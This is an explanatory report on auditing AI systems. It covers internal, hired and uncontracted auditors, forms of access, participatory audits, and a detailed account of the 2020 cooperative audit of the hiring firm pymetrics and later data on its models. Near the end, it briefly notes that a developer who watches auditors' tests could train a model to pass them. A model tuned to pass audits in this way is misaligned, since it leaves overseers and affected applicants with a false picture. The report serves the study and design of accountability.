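# Cooperative and third-party audits of AI systems, and who takes part in them

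## What is an audit of an AI system, and who can carry one out?

An AI audit is an independent assessment of whether an AI system, or the organisation behind it, meets stated expectations. Its aim is to hold someone to account. Companies, regulators, journalists and academics all carry out AI audits, and some laws now require them. The practice borrows from financial auditing, security testing, and field experiments in which social scientists send employers matched job applications to see which applicants get called back.

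The word "audit" has no settled meaning. The German Marshall Fund's *AI Audit-Washing and Accountability* warns that in a law it may mean anything from a company's assessment of itself to a rigorous review by independent people with access to the data. The definition above follows Birhane, Steed and colleagues (2024), in *AI auditing*, a survey of audit practice in universities, journalism, government and business. It has four parts, which a hiring tool can illustrate. Suppose an imaginary software company sells employers a program that reads job applications, sorts them by type of job, gives each one a score between 0 and 1, and recommends a phone interview for everyone above a cut-off. The layout of the program comes from Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*.

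The assessment has to be independent, meaning that the people who do it did not build the program, though they may work for the same company. It needs a specific target, which here is this program rather than hiring software in general. It also needs stated expectations, which can be as vague as a principle of fairness or as exact as the four-fifths rule, an American rule of thumb under which the group with the lowest pass rate should pass at least 80% as often as the group with the highest. If the program passes 50 of every 100 men and 35 of every 100 women, the ratio of the two rates, called the impact ratio, is 0.7, so the program does not meet the rule. Lastly, the assessment has to aim at accountability, so a paper on fairness that has no bearing on what anyone should do about a real system does not count.

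Who sets the expectations for an audit matters a good deal. When US regulators settle privacy cases, they often require the company to obtain an outside assessment, which measures it against its own goals. The German Marshall Fund recounts that Google once submitted an assessment that suggested perfect compliance, although courts had ruled against its services in the same period. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) applies this lesson to frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models. It recommends that auditors check them against laws and good industry practice as well as their own claims, since a company that claims very little can easily live up to it.

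Four neighbouring activities overlap with auditing:

- A benchmark is a fixed set of test tasks that yields a score, and it leaves open whether the score is good enough.
- Red teaming is a deliberate attempt to make a system misbehave, usually in order to find weaknesses and not to reach a verdict.
- An impact assessment is a forecast of the harm a system might do, which the organisation responsible for the system normally writes itself, before launch.
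- Certification is a formal statement that a product meets a standard, such as the CE label that the EU's AI Act requires on high-risk systems, as Verma, Padh and Thelisson (2025), in *Can AI be Auditable?*, explain.

An auditor may well use a benchmark or a red team to gather evidence, and a certifier may rely on an audit.

### Four kinds of auditor

The company's own staff can audit the hiring program if they did not build it. These internal auditors can usually see everything, and they are well placed to get faults repaired. Outsiders seldom learn what they find, but in 2018 the press reported that Amazon had abandoned a recruiting tool after an internal review. According to *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking System* (2026), the tool had learned to mark down résumés that contained the word "women's".

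The company can also hire an outside auditor, who sees what the contract allows. *Who Audits the Auditors?* (2022), a study of the auditing trade based on a survey and interviews, describes how the consultancy ORCAA audited HireVue, a firm that screens job candidates. ORCAA read HireVue's documentation and interviewed people inside and outside the firm. HireVue then required people to sign a non-disclosure agreement to read the final report, and critics accused it of misrepresenting the results. A hired auditor of the imaginary program might likewise question its engineers at length, and the applicants might never see the findings.

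An outside auditor with no contract with the developer chooses what to test, how to test it and when to publish, but can use only the access available to anyone. In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) ran a large audit with this kind of access. They took about 6,000 real job postings and created pairs of fictitious applicants matched in education, work history, age and gender. In each pair, one applicant had a distinctively Black name and the other a distinctively White name. Through commercial services, they instructed fourteen language models to act as a hiring manager and answer "yes" or "no" to giving each applicant a phone interview. Each model evaluated 24,024 pairs. The oldest model, OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo from 2023, answered "yes" 2.12 percentage points more often for applicants with White names. The thirteen newer models showed either no significant gap or a gap of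 up to 3.01 percentage points in favour of applicants with Black names.

That is strong evidence about those models under those instructions. It does not show whether any particular hiring product is biased, because a vendor adds its own instructions, filters and cut-offs, and Gao and colleagues stress that the bias depends on which model an employer uses and how someone prompts it. Birhane and colleagues note that auditors without a contract also have trouble getting the information they need, and that companies may retaliate or attack their methods once the results are out.

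Government regulators can also audit AI systems. Between August 2023 and May 2024, the UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), audited consenting providers of recruitment software. Its staff read policies and design documents and interviewed the providers' privacy and technical staff. The ICO's *AI tools in recruitment* (2024) reports that some tools let recruiters filter out candidates with certain legally protected characteristics. Others guessed a candidate's gender or ethnicity from the application, sometimes from the name alone, often without the candidate's knowledge. The ICO made 296 recommendations, and the providers accepted 97% of them in full and the rest in part.

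Swapping names, as Gao and colleagues did, would not have uncovered a secret guess about ethnicity that the software stored but did not use in its scores. An auditor who only reads documents can miss a small bias in the scores that nobody at the company has measured. The same program can therefore pass one audit and fail another even if neither auditor made a mistake.

### Two meanings of "third party"

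Researchers and legislators use "third party" to mean nearly opposite things. *Who Audits the Auditors?* uses it only for auditors who have no contract with the auditee (the company or public body under audit), and calls hired outsiders "second-party" auditors. Cen and Alur also limit "third-party" to auditors the auditee has not hired, including regulators and journalists. Birhane and colleagues go further and class a hired firm as "internal", even where a statute calls it independent.

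By contrast, the AI safety law that Illinois enacted in July 2026 has large frontier developers hire their own auditors. From 2028, each must retain "a third party to perform an independent audit of compliance" every year (quoted in DLA Piper, 2026). The bill on the Illinois General Assembly's website also lets the developer pay the auditor, as long as the payment does not depend on the result and neither side has a financial interest in the other.

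| Who audits | Birhane and colleagues | *Who Audits the Auditors?* | Cen and Alur | Usage from here on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The auditee's own staff | internal | first-party | internal | internal |
| An outsider whom the auditee hires | internal | second-party | external | third-party, with a contract |
| An outsider with no contract | external | third-party | third-party | third-party, without a contract |

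The label "third-party" matters because it suggests that the auditor is independent of the auditee. When the screening company pymetrics advertised an audit it had paid for as "third-party", many researchers objected in an open letter. Still, the new laws use the term in its wider sense. In this report, a third-party audit is any audit by people outside the auditee, with or without a contract, and the distinction is noted where it matters.

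A cooperative audit is a third-party audit that the auditee agrees to and supports by giving access to its code, data, documents or staff. An outsider audit is done without the auditee's help and often without its knowledge. The auditee doesn't have to hire the auditor for an audit to be cooperative. The ICO's audits, for example, were cooperative, although the ICO is a regulator.

### What auditors can examine, and how deeply

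Auditors can examine a model, a whole product or a company's practices. In the hiring program, the model is the component that turns an application into a score. The product also includes the sorting, the cut-off and the screen on which a recruiter sees the recommendation. The company's practices include how it gathers data, who can stop a release and how it handles complaints. A product can treat people unfairly even if its model has no measurable bias, for instance if the cut-off is much higher for one type of job than for another. Rules do not always specify which of these an audit must cover. New York City requires a yearly bias audit of automated hiring tools, but Cen and Alur point out that its rules do not make clear whether the auditor examines the tool alone or the entire hiring decision.

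Brundage and colleagues argue that audits of frontier developers should cover the whole organisation. A company can do harm with a model it never releases, or have a dangerous one stolen, and tests of its public products would reveal neither.

Access comes in three main forms. With black-box access, the auditor can only submit inputs and see the outputs. For the hiring program, the auditor could submit pairs of applications that differ in one detail and compare their scores. The auditor can learn that a detail lowers the score, but not why or whether anyone at the company knew.

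Auditors can answer those questions if they have access to internal documents and staff. They can read how the company chose its training data and whether it ever tested for bias, and ask the engineers about gaps in the record. For frontier developers, Brundage and colleagues list sources that include design documents, incident reports, board minutes and informal conversations with employees.

An auditor with white-box access, meaning access to the code and the model's internals, can also inspect the weights, the numbers that the model learned in training. That may help the auditor trace which parts of an application lowered its score. The auditor can also train the model further to see which hidden behaviours emerge with little extra training. Some arrangements give only part of this access, such as the probabilities behind each answer but not the weights. The forms of access can't all be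 ranked from least to most. The ICO's staff, for example, read many internal documents, but nothing in their published method required them to inspect a model's internals.

Cen and Alur argue that a proper audit needs at least the ability to query the model. The same training data or training procedure can produce models that behave quite differently, so auditors must query the finished model to learn what applicants will face. Queries also protect trade secrets, and auditors can reuse the same test after the company swaps in a new model. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, argue that queries are not enough. Access to a system's internals lets auditors run stronger attacks on it and interpret it more thoroughly, and access to documents helps them choose better tests.

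These positions conflict less than the titles suggest, since Cen and Alur set a minimum for access and concede that queries cannot reveal a developer's intentions. They also claim that the results of query-only audits are guaranteed to match how the system behaves in practice, but this is true only if the auditor queries the same version that the employer runs, with the same instructions and the same cut-off. An auditor limited to queries may have no way to check this.

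### Who else can take part, and how much say they have

People other than auditors can also contribute to an audit. The developers of the hiring program know how it works. Domain experts, who are skilled in the field where a system is used, know what it should do. For the hiring program, they might be occupational psychologists or employment lawyers. The recruiters who read the scores are the program's end users, and the applicants are its decision subjects, the people about whom the system makes or informs a decision, even if they never use it. Civil society groups may speak for applicants or run their own audits, and regulators can set or enforce the rules.

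End users and decision subjects often have no technical training in AI. A person who has a stake in a system but lacks that training is a non-expert stakeholder, even if they are an expert in another field, as a recruiter with twenty years in the job is in hiring. End users and decision subjects also want different things from an audit. A recruiter may care most about whether the program finds good candidates, while an applicant may want to know why it turned her down. An applicant can take part only if she knows the program was used, which is one reason *Who Audits the Auditors?* recommends telling people when an algorithm helps to decide about them. The paper also calls for directly involving the people a system is most likely to harm.

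A participatory audit is one in which people who use a system, or whom it affects, help to set the questions, do the testing or judge the results. In *The Participatory Turn in AI Design*, Delgado, Yang and colleagues (2023) distinguish four degrees of participation in designing AI systems, which can also be applied to audits. An auditor of the hiring program could consult applicants, for example by surveying them about their worries. The auditor could include them by having them debate a list of possible harms that the auditor drew up. The auditor could collaborate with them, so that applicants help to write the test applications. Or the applicants could own the audit, which means they would decide what to look for, choose the standard and the method, and give the verdict.

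What participants may decide, and at what stage, shows which of these is going on better than how many of them there are. Birhane and colleagues divide a typical audit into finding out which harms to look for, setting the standard, testing the system, and passing on the results to people who can act on them. Applicants who help only with the first stage have no say in how much bias is too much. In design work, the weaker forms of participation are by far the most common. Delgado and colleagues examined 80 self-described participatory projects. In 68 of them, the designers gathered people's preferences or values through methods such as surveys, interviews and role-play, and in 57 of those 68 they did so only once. Only eight of the 80 gave participants any say over the model itself, and none let them decide against using AI.

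## How does a cooperative audit work?

The term "cooperative audit" comes from an audit of the American screening company pymetrics, which four computer scientists from Northeastern University in Boston carried out in the summer of 2020. *Building and Auditing Fair Algorithms* (Wilson, Ghosh et al., 2021) describes the audit and explains why the team wanted a new name for it. The auditors did not work for pymetrics, as internal auditors would, but they could read its source code, which outsiders seldom can. As far as they knew, no outside team had publicly documented a fairness audit of a willing company before, and they hoped others would copy the procedure.

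Pymetrics asked applicants to play twelve short online games that it had adapted from psychological experiments. The company used the games, which have no winners or losers, to measure traits such as appetite for risk. To build a model for a job, it usually had 50 to 100 of the employer's best performers in that job play the games too. A program then learned to distinguish their play from that of a comparison sample and scored applicants by how closely they resembled the best performers. Applicants typically had to reach the 50th percentile to be recommended and the 70th to be "highly recommended".

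Pymetrics claimed that every model it released met the four-fifths rule. Before a release, its data scientists ran the model on a "bias group", usually more than 10,000 past players who had volunteered their gender and race, and compared the groups' pass rates. If the impact ratio was below 0.8, they looked for another model, and if they found none that passed, they released nothing. The auditors wanted to know whether the company did this.

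### The contract

Northeastern and pymetrics signed a contract in March 2020, before the work began. It limited the audit to how the company trained and tested models for its standard game-based product. The auditors agreed not to question the choice of the four-fifths rule, the use of the impact ratio to measure it, the list of demographic groups, or the decision to test for bias only after training. They also left out the company's yearly checks on models already in use, its handling of personal data, and whether the games measure anything that matters for a job.

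Anyone can read these terms. *Algorithm Audits*, a web page about the Northeastern team's work, links to the contract, the work plan, the budget and a promise by the lead auditor, Christo Wilson, not to take a job with a competitor of pymetrics. Only the company's source code, data and internal manuals were confidential. The auditors could publish everything else, including results that made pymetrics look bad.

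If the auditors found a fault, however, they had to give the company 30 days to fix it before making it public. They borrowed this rule from computer security, where researchers give a software maker time to repair a hole before attackers hear of it. The reason for delay applies less well to a biased hiring model, because early disclosure would mostly help the applicants, who otherwise go on playing the games for another month without knowing about the bias.

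Pymetrics could read the auditors' drafts, but the auditors decided the final text. Some auditors are stricter about review. Rumman Chowdhury, founder of the auditing company Parity, told The Markup that she had declined audits when companies insisted on reviewing them before publication (*Can Auditing Eliminate Bias from Algorithms?*, 2021).

Deciding whether to take money from pymetrics was harder. The auditors knew it would make people doubt them. But if only unpaid audits counted as objective, only people with another source of income could do them, and the graduate students on the team would have worked for nothing. After asking other academics for advice, they accepted payment on conditions. Pymetrics paid a grant to the university, not fees to the auditors. Wilson, Mislove and colleagues add in *Auditing the pymetrics Model Generation Process*, their report to the company, that the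 money came in instalments over the summer and did not depend on performance. All of it arrived before they handed over their findings, so pymetrics could not hold any back because of a bad result.

### Inside the company's code

The auditors first spent a day with pymetrics employees, who demonstrated their tools and explained how they built models. The company then supplied eight notebooks, files that combine program code with notes and results. One was the blank template its data scientists use to start each new job. Six came from recent work for clients. The company had picked five of these at random from the previous six months, and the sixth was for a client that had asked for extensive changes to the fairness test. The auditors focused mostly on the eighth notebook, which came with all the data behind it, including players' gender and race but not their names.

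The auditors worked only on a virtual machine, a rented computer in Amazon's cloud that pymetrics had set up and paid for. This kept the code and data from leaking. It also meant that pymetrics chose the equipment, and the machine had too little memory for larger versions of some methods the auditors tried.

Pymetrics knew that the auditors would examine how it trained and tested its models, and that they might use fake data. It didn't know which tests they would run. On the first day the auditors asked only general questions. When they later needed technical help or more data, they didn't explain why, and the company's staff didn't press them. An auditee that knows the tests in advance can prepare for them.

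After their analysis, the auditors watched a pymetrics data scientist train, test and release a model in a live demonstration. They wanted to confirm that the notebooks matched the company's real practice.

### Five questions and the answers

The auditors asked five questions about the company's claim. They found that the code applied the four-fifths rule as the company's documents described, both for men and women and for five racial and ethnic groups. They also found that the models did not use gender or race as an input. The training data contained neither, nor any obvious stand-in such as a postcode. Only the data for the bias group included that information.

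The auditors used made-up data to test whether a dishonest client could trick pymetrics into releasing a biased model. A client might, for instance, submit gameplay data from an all-white, all-male group of employees, or have one person play fifty times and pass the results off as those of fifty people. None of the simulated attacks worked, because the code either failed to find a model that met the four-fifths rule or found one despite the bad data.

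The company's software would not have stopped a careless or dishonest data scientist from training a biased model, skipping the fairness test and uploading the model for use. Instead, the company required whoever built a model to answer a checklist of more than 100 questions, copy in the pass rates and justify any departure from the usual method. A second data scientist then reviewed the checklist and the notebook. The auditors considered this reasonable protection, since a deliberately biased release would take two people working together.

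Finally, the auditors examined whether the way pymetrics prepared its data could mislead the fairness test, concentrating on missing data. Players sometimes skip a game or lose their connection halfway, and pymetrics filled each gap with the median, the middle value among all players. Wilson and colleagues found that Black players tended to have more gaps than others. They also found that groups played differently. Of the 64 measurements that the games produced, between 30% and 47% differed significantly between men and women, depending on the statistical test. The median of all players could therefore misrepresent a group, most often Black players.

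To see how much this mattered, the auditors took the 8,120 players in the bias group who had no gaps, deleted some of their values and tried to restore them with seven methods. The company's method did worst. The auditors then used each of the better methods to fill the real gaps in the bias group and repeated the fairness test on the company's chosen model. The flaw did not change the result for that model, which still met the four-fifths rule at every cut-off up to the 80th percentile. That is stricter than the two cut-offs pymetrics normally used. The auditors had full data for only one client's job, and they warned that their comparison of methods might not hold for others.

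Wilson and colleagues could not directly audit whether the bias group resembled the people who would actually apply. Its members had all chosen to answer questions about their gender and race, and all had applied in the past to the kinds of employer that used pymetrics. The company reported that more than 75% of players answered those questions. It also supplied its own study of about 40,000 people who had applied to four of its clients, in which different groups were about equally willing to answer. But Wilson and colleagues thought that only close study of job seekers themselves could settle the question.

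The auditors were also reassured by the yearly checks, in which pymetrics said it retested each model on its real applicants and replaced any model that failed. But the contract had excluded those checks from the audit, so the auditors had to rely on the company's word about whether real people from different groups pass at similar rates, which is probably the question that matters most to an applicant.

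Their verdict was that pymetrics had passed, subject to these limits.

### What the four-fifths rule can miss

The auditors had agreed to look at gender and race separately, not at combinations such as Black women. Separate checks can hide a low pass rate for one combination. For example, suppose 100 Black women, 100 Black men, 100 white women and 100 white men apply for a job, and a model passes 32 of the Black women and 50 people in each of the other three groups.

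| Comparison | Lower pass rate | Higher pass rate | Impact ratio | Four-fifths rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women and men | 82 of 200 (41%) | 100 of 200 (50%) | 0.82 | passes |
| Black and white applicants | 82 of 200 (41%) | 100 of 200 (50%) | 0.82 | passes |
| Black women and any other group | 32 of 100 (32%) | 50 of 100 (50%) | 0.64 | fails |

The white women raise the average for women, and the Black men raise the average for Black applicants. Both comparisons that pymetrics made would be above 0.8, even though Black women pass only 64% as often as everyone else.

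A gap of this size is unlikely to be due to chance. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026), a later study of pymetrics' own records, treats a gap as adverse impact only if the ratio is below 0.8 and the gap is statistically significant. A gap is significant if the difference between the two pass rates, divided by the difference that chance alone would typically produce, is at least 1.96. When Black women are compared with any one of the other groups, the pooled pass rate is 41%, so the result is 0.18 ÷ √(0.41 × 0.59 × (1/100 + 1/100)), or about 2.6.

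According to Wilson and colleagues, pymetrics was interested in looking at combined groups, but they were left out because the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that enforces employment discrimination law, did not recognise them as protected categories. A company that gave up some accuracy to meet a standard outside the regulations might face a legal challenge. That risk is a reason for caution in changing a model, but a much weaker reason for not measuring the gap, because an auditor can calculate the 0.64 and publish it without changing the model.

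### Criticisms and replies

Pymetrics paid for the audit, and four of its staff, including its chief executive, Frida Polli, are among the published paper's eight authors. Bommasani and colleagues describe it as a "pymetrics-funded study". Wilson and colleagues reply that the payment terms removed any reward for a good verdict, and that pymetrics contributed to the paper's background, design and discussion but did not materially write or alter the methods or results. The Northeastern team alone wrote the separate report to the company. That report is public except for a section on how the models are trained, which the auditors removed at the company's request.

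A comparison of the two texts mostly supports this defence, with one small exception. The auditors also trained new models after filling gaps in the data by other methods. According to their report to the company, one of these models had a clearly better impact ratio than the company's model at the strictest cut-off they discuss, though it identified fewer of the high performers. Another was about as fair as the company's model and identified slightly more of them. The joint paper says only that the team could find no alternative that outperformed the original "in terms of fairness or predictive performance", and it omits the figures for brevity. Including them would not have changed the verdict, but the joint paper alone gives a slightly more favourable picture than the report.

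Critics have objected more to the audit's scope. Sloane, Moss and Chowdhury (2022), in *A Silicon Valley love triangle*, cite the pymetrics audit as an example of an audit covering only a narrow set of concerns that the developer chose in advance. The auditors could check whether pymetrics followed its rule, but they had promised not to ask whether the rule was a good one. They defend this scope by pointing out that the rule came from US regulators, not the company, and that a clear written standard made a firm verdict possible. Polli told Fortune (2019) that the rule was a "minimum standard for avoiding bias" and that most common hiring practices fall short of it. The auditors conceded that applicants might care more about something else, such as whether the games predict performance equally well for every group.

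Sloane and colleagues also doubt that the way people play games predicts much about how they will do at work. They trace the idea that testing can reveal innate ability to eugenics, and they want psychologists, social scientists and historians on audit teams to examine such assumptions. This seems to me the most serious gap in the audit, because a company that chose applicants by tossing a coin would satisfy the four-fifths rule over a large number of applicants.

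Wilson did not dispute the gap. "I don't feel entirely qualified to do that work," he told HR Brew in *What does an "audit" for bias in automated hiring tech really mean?*, because the games come from cognitive science and he is a computer scientist. Pymetrics had shown the auditors a confidential presentation on how well its games worked, and the auditors urged the company to publish the results. Polli told HR Brew that a study of how well the games worked was under review for publication.

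The auditors also assumed that the code, documents and data they received were the ones pymetrics really used, and their main check on this was the live demonstration. A demonstration can show that the company was able to follow its procedure that day, but not that it always did. Pymetrics let clients customise the process, even to replace the four-fifths rule with another measure, and the auditors made no claims about models built that way. Their findings also applied only to the code as it stood in summer 2020. One way to address this last limit is to use embedded assessors, who are outside evaluators with continuing access to a company.

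### When does a narrow audit become audit-washing?

Audit-washing is when a company uses a weak or narrow audit to claim credit it has not earned. The German Marshall Fund compares it to greenwashing and warns that a poor audit can be worse than none, because it can excuse harms it ought to expose. Ryan Carrier of ForHumanity, an organisation that trains AI auditors, told HR Brew that the reviews of companies like pymetrics and HireVue were "a consulting gig" rather than audits. He wanted independent standards, certified auditors and no feedback to the company during the audit. Another HR Brew interviewee thought it would be a mistake to wait a decade or two for such standards when the four-fifths rule was ready to use.

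The charge does not fit the Northeastern team's own publications very well, since they list at length what the auditors did not examine. The problem arises when other people describe the result. Axios' *Taming the wild west of AI-based hiring* reported Polli as saying that the team had audited the company's tests to ensure they "didn't produce a disparate impact on race or gender". The auditors had actually checked a procedure for screening models before release, and had not measured what happened to real applicants.

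HireVue's audit drew much more criticism, although ORCAA interviewed job candidates as well as HireVue's employees, customers and experts on fairness, and drew up a list of concerns for the company to address. Wilson and colleagues describe talking to pymetrics' staff but not to any job seekers. HireVue also hired a second firm, Landers Workforce Science, to assess whether its tests were valid, which the pymetrics audit did not do.

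ORCAA did not look at HireVue's code or training data, and it considered only one use of the software, a test for early-career candidates. In a January 2021 press release, HireVue quoted ORCAA as finding that the software's predictions "work as advertised with regard to fairness and bias issues". When accused of misrepresenting the audit, HireVue told The Markup that the press release had specified the scope and that the report was available to the public, though only to people who signed a non-disclosure agreement. HireVue also said that it had not limited ORCAA's access and that ORCAA had asked to focus on a single use. If so, an auditor may choose a narrow scope without pressure from the company.

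Cathy O'Neil, ORCAA's founder, told The Markup that she could not comment on the audit. HireVue could therefore describe the findings as it liked while the auditor stayed silent, which the pymetrics contract would not have allowed. O'Neil has since defended audits done without inside access in the mathbabe blog post *Black box auditing is fine* (2024), which replies to the argument by Casper and colleagues that such audits are not rigorous enough.

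Even when auditors are free to publish, the company may not act on their findings. In 2018 Facebook, now Meta, commissioned a civil rights audit from Laura Murphy, a former official of the American Civil Liberties Union, and Megan Cacace, a partner at the firm Relman Colfax. In their 89-page report of July 2020, they harshly criticized the company's handling of hate speech and election misinformation. The company promised to adopt more of their proposals but said it would not make every change. The German Marshall Fund points out that the audit had no agreed standard to measure the company against and no way to make it act. Pymetrics' auditors had a standard, though a narrow one, but they had no power to enforce anything either.

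### What later data showed

After another company acquired pymetrics in August 2022, Bommasani and colleagues used pymetrics' records, with the company's cooperation, for a second, much larger study. They obtained about 4.2 million applications that 3.4 million people had made to 156 employers between December 2018 and December 2022. Under their agreement, pymetrics could not edit, restrict or veto the research. They could see what the models had recommended for real applicants, whereas the Northeastern team had tested models on past players.

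Combined across jobs, the models recommended 58.3% of white applicants and 52.5% of Black applicants, an impact ratio of 0.90, which looks fine. Pymetrics' own researchers had published a similar analysis. But US guidelines judge each job separately, and combining the figures can hide a bad result in one job behind a good result in another. In an invented example, one job's model passes 30 of 100 Black applicants and 50 of 100 white applicants, while another's passes 60 of 100 Black applicants and 50 of 100 white applicants. The first job fails with an impact ratio of 0.6, but the two jobs together have pass rates of 45% and 50%, a ratio of 0.9.

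Bommasani and colleagues found adverse impact against Black applicants in 10.62% of the 772 positions with enough data on them. Those positions received 25.87% of all applications from Black applicants. For Asian applicants, the figures were 5.32% of positions and 14.74% of applications. These results account for the fact that some positions would fail by chance when researchers test hundreds of them. Most applicants had not stated their race, and the researchers expect the true numbers to be higher.

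Pymetrics' internal instructions, which Wilson and colleagues quote in their report to the company, also called for a separate test for each position and location, so the later team held the company to its own existing written standard. By contrast, the official guidance on New York City's audit law appears to call for pooling the data.

These findings show that a company could pass a careful audit of its procedure while a substantial minority of its models had unequal results in use. They do not directly refute the 2020 audit, which concluded that the company's code blocked models that failed the rule on the bias group. That may well have been true, but models that passed could still fail in use because real applicants for a particular job can differ from the bias group, as the auditors had warned. Some of the failing positions may also have used customised models, or models from before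 or after the audit. The figures do not prove that the yearly checks failed either, since a model that pymetrics withdrew after a year would still appear in the data. Adverse impact alone does not prove that an employer broke the law, but it can be enough to start an investigation.

The wider data also revealed a problem that auditing one model at a time could not find. Among people who applied to ten positions through pymetrics, 4% were not recommended for any of them, more than would be expected if the decisions were independent. The company reused a person's game results for up to 330 days, so one poor result could hurt an applicant's chances with several employers. At the researchers' request, pymetrics also ran a random sample of applicants through 495 of its models. At least 52 models would have recommended each applicant, so people who were rejected for every position might have done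 better by applying elsewhere. Bommasani and colleagues still could not say whether the models picked good employees, because they had no independent measure of applicants' quality.

Harver, which now owns pymetrics, did not respond when Lichtenberg asked for comment on the study for *Largest study of AI hiring algorithms to date finds 'clear racial disparities'* (2026). Cooperative audits have continued elsewhere, including the ICO's audits of British recruitment software, but the Northeastern team's web page lists no collaborative audit besides the one of pymetrics. O'Neil told The Markup that companies hold back partly because their lawyers fear that if an auditor finds a problem they can't fix, they can no longer say they didn't know. Bommasani and colleagues worry that their results will make other companies less willing to share data, and suggest that legislators consider requiring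 access for researchers, as the EU already does for very large online platforms.

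## What would make outside audits independent and thorough?

The pymetrics audit was unusually open, but the company paid for it, agreed on its scope in advance and supplied the code and data. Researchers and civil society groups have proposed ways to make auditors less dependent on the companies they audit in each of these respects. Many of their ideas come from older kinds of audit, such as audits of company accounts, factories and nursing homes.

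### Choosing and paying the auditor

In *Outsider Oversight*, Raji, Xu and colleagues (2022) compared audit systems in finance, environmental protection, health care and other fields, and reviewed research on which features make audits work. They conclude that a company should ideally neither choose its auditor nor pay it directly. If the company does both, sets the scope and access, and faces few consequences afterwards, the audit may be no different in practice from an internal audit. They count the pymetrics audit among compromised audits because the company helped frame the questions.

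Car emissions testing shows how auditors can come under pressure to be lenient. Drivers who can choose a testing station tend to avoid those that fail their cars, so stations compete to be lenient. Stations with more chances to sell drivers other services were also more likely to pass cars that did not meet the standard. The accounting firm Arthur Andersen similarly sold consulting services to the energy company Enron while auditing it. Enron overstated its profits by $1.5 billion.

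The best evidence for a remedy is a two-year randomised trial of environmental audits that the economist Esther Duflo and colleagues ran in the Indian state of Gujarat. Auditors reported more accurately when they were paid from a common pool than when the inspected firms paid them. The trial also assigned auditors to plants at random and rechecked some of their readings, so it supports making these changes together more strongly than it supports changing only who pays.

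For AI, Raji and colleagues suggest that a regulator or an accreditation body could choose the auditor, or that a central fund could pay. Brundage and colleagues add other possible payers, including insurers, large customers and the whole industry through a levy. They think insurers deserve particular attention because an insurer that underestimates a risk loses money. But an insurer has little reason to pay for studying harms it will never have to cover. For example, a rejected job applicant who never learns why is unlikely to cost the insurer anything. Brundage and colleagues recommend no single model, because few studies have tested the alternatives.

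The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes one institution to provide accreditation, funding and independence. It argues that AI safety claims still rest entirely on companies' own tests and on vendors the companies select, which is an overstatement, since government institutes in the UK and the US have tested some models before release. A single institution with that much power would also be a natural target for lobbying, and public bodies can also miss problems. Raji and colleagues point out that for years the US standards agency, NIST, regularly tested face recognition software without comparing error rates between demographic groups. When it did compare them, it found that some systems misidentified Asian and African American people up to 100 times as often as white men.

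Without changing who pays, auditors can limit how much they depend on any one client. Other industries often consider a client too important once it provides 10% or 15% of a firm's annual fees. An auditor would need ten equally paying clients to keep each at 10%, and there may not be that many frontier developers willing to hire it. Many people who understand frontier AI also own shares in the companies that build it. Brundage and colleagues would bar lead auditors from holding shares in the company being audited but let other team members take part if they disclose theirs.

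The AI Evaluator Forum, an association that eight evaluation organisations founded in December 2025, has written some of these ideas into a standard called AEF-1. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, argues that the standard has many gaps. Its employment check does not cover recent jobs, past consulting or pending job offers, and the evaluators' donors may hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies. He also argues that AEF-1 cannot stop an evaluator from going easy on a company in the hope of being invited back. Changing how evaluators are paid would not solve this problem, because even an evaluator with its own money needs the company's permission to return. Only a right of access that the company cannot withdraw would solve it.

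### Accreditation and an auditor of auditors

Accreditation means that a recognised body certifies an auditor as competent and can withdraw the certification. The US Food and Drug Administration, for instance, may withdraw accreditation from an auditor who approved a food supplier later linked to a disease outbreak. Among the audit systems that Raji and colleagues surveyed, every one in which the auditee chooses and pays the auditor requires the auditor to be accredited.

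NTIA's *Ecosystem Requirements* (2024), part of a US government report on AI accountability, quotes with approval the claim that research "strongly supports" training, standardisation and accreditation for AI auditors. The evidence for training is strong. In one study, food safety inspectors who saw the same conditions disagreed 60% of the time about how to apply the health code, and a randomised trial found that training and peer review made them more accurate and consistent. The evidence for certification is weaker. The closest studies are of government licences, and several found that stricter licensing did not improve accountants' work or the results of dental treatment.

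Licences also tend to reduce the number of people who can do the work, and AI auditors are already scarce. NTIA warned in 2024 that the supply of capable evaluators lagged behind the pace of innovation. Brundage and colleagues estimate that only a few hundred people work full-time on outside safety evaluations of frontier AI. They propose training academic researchers as auditors and letting people without accreditation do technical work under an accredited lead. The European think tank interface wants the EU and its member states to build a market of assessors through grants and competitions.

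Someone also has to check the auditors. After Enron collapsed, the US Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which sets standards for the auditors of listed companies and inspects their work. Raji and colleagues cite research finding that the board's inspections drove some of the weaker auditors out of the market. Auditors the board could inspect also did better work than those it could not, although the second group mostly audited foreign companies and may have differed in other ways. Raji and colleagues want a similar board for AI, as do Brundage and colleagues. One promising way for such a board to judge an audit is to give a second team the same access and see whether they reach the same conclusions.

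Raji and colleagues would also require every auditor to file a report in a register that publishes at least a summary, so that a company could not use a non-disclosure agreement to hide a bad result. But publishing results can backfire. When ten US jurisdictions published hygiene grades for restaurants, the grades gradually rose and became inconsistent, and the scheme drew inspectors away from more serious hazards.

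### Access without giving away secrets

Casper and colleagues argued in 2024 that auditors need to do more than query a system, and that technical, physical and legal safeguards could limit the risk of leaks from greater access. According to Brundage and colleagues, most outside evaluators of frontier AI still had only the access of an ordinary user at the end of 2025.

Companies have real reasons to be cautious about sharing confidential information with auditors. A thief who copies a model's weights can run it without any of the developer's safeguards, privacy law protects some training data, and an auditor with several clients might carry ideas from one to another. Raji and colleagues reply that every audit system they surveyed gives auditors some confidential information, so secrecy cannot justify a refusal. Companies and auditors still have to work out how to share such information.

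The simplest methods are to run background checks on auditors and have them work on the company's premises or on monitored laptops. The company can also divide the most sensitive material among them, but then they might all miss how the parts fit together.

A secure evaluation environment lets an auditor test a model without being able to copy it, and prevents the company from watching the tests and training the model to pass them. OpenMined, a developer of privacy software, has tried this with Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute on specially protected chips, but only with small models that were not in commercial use.

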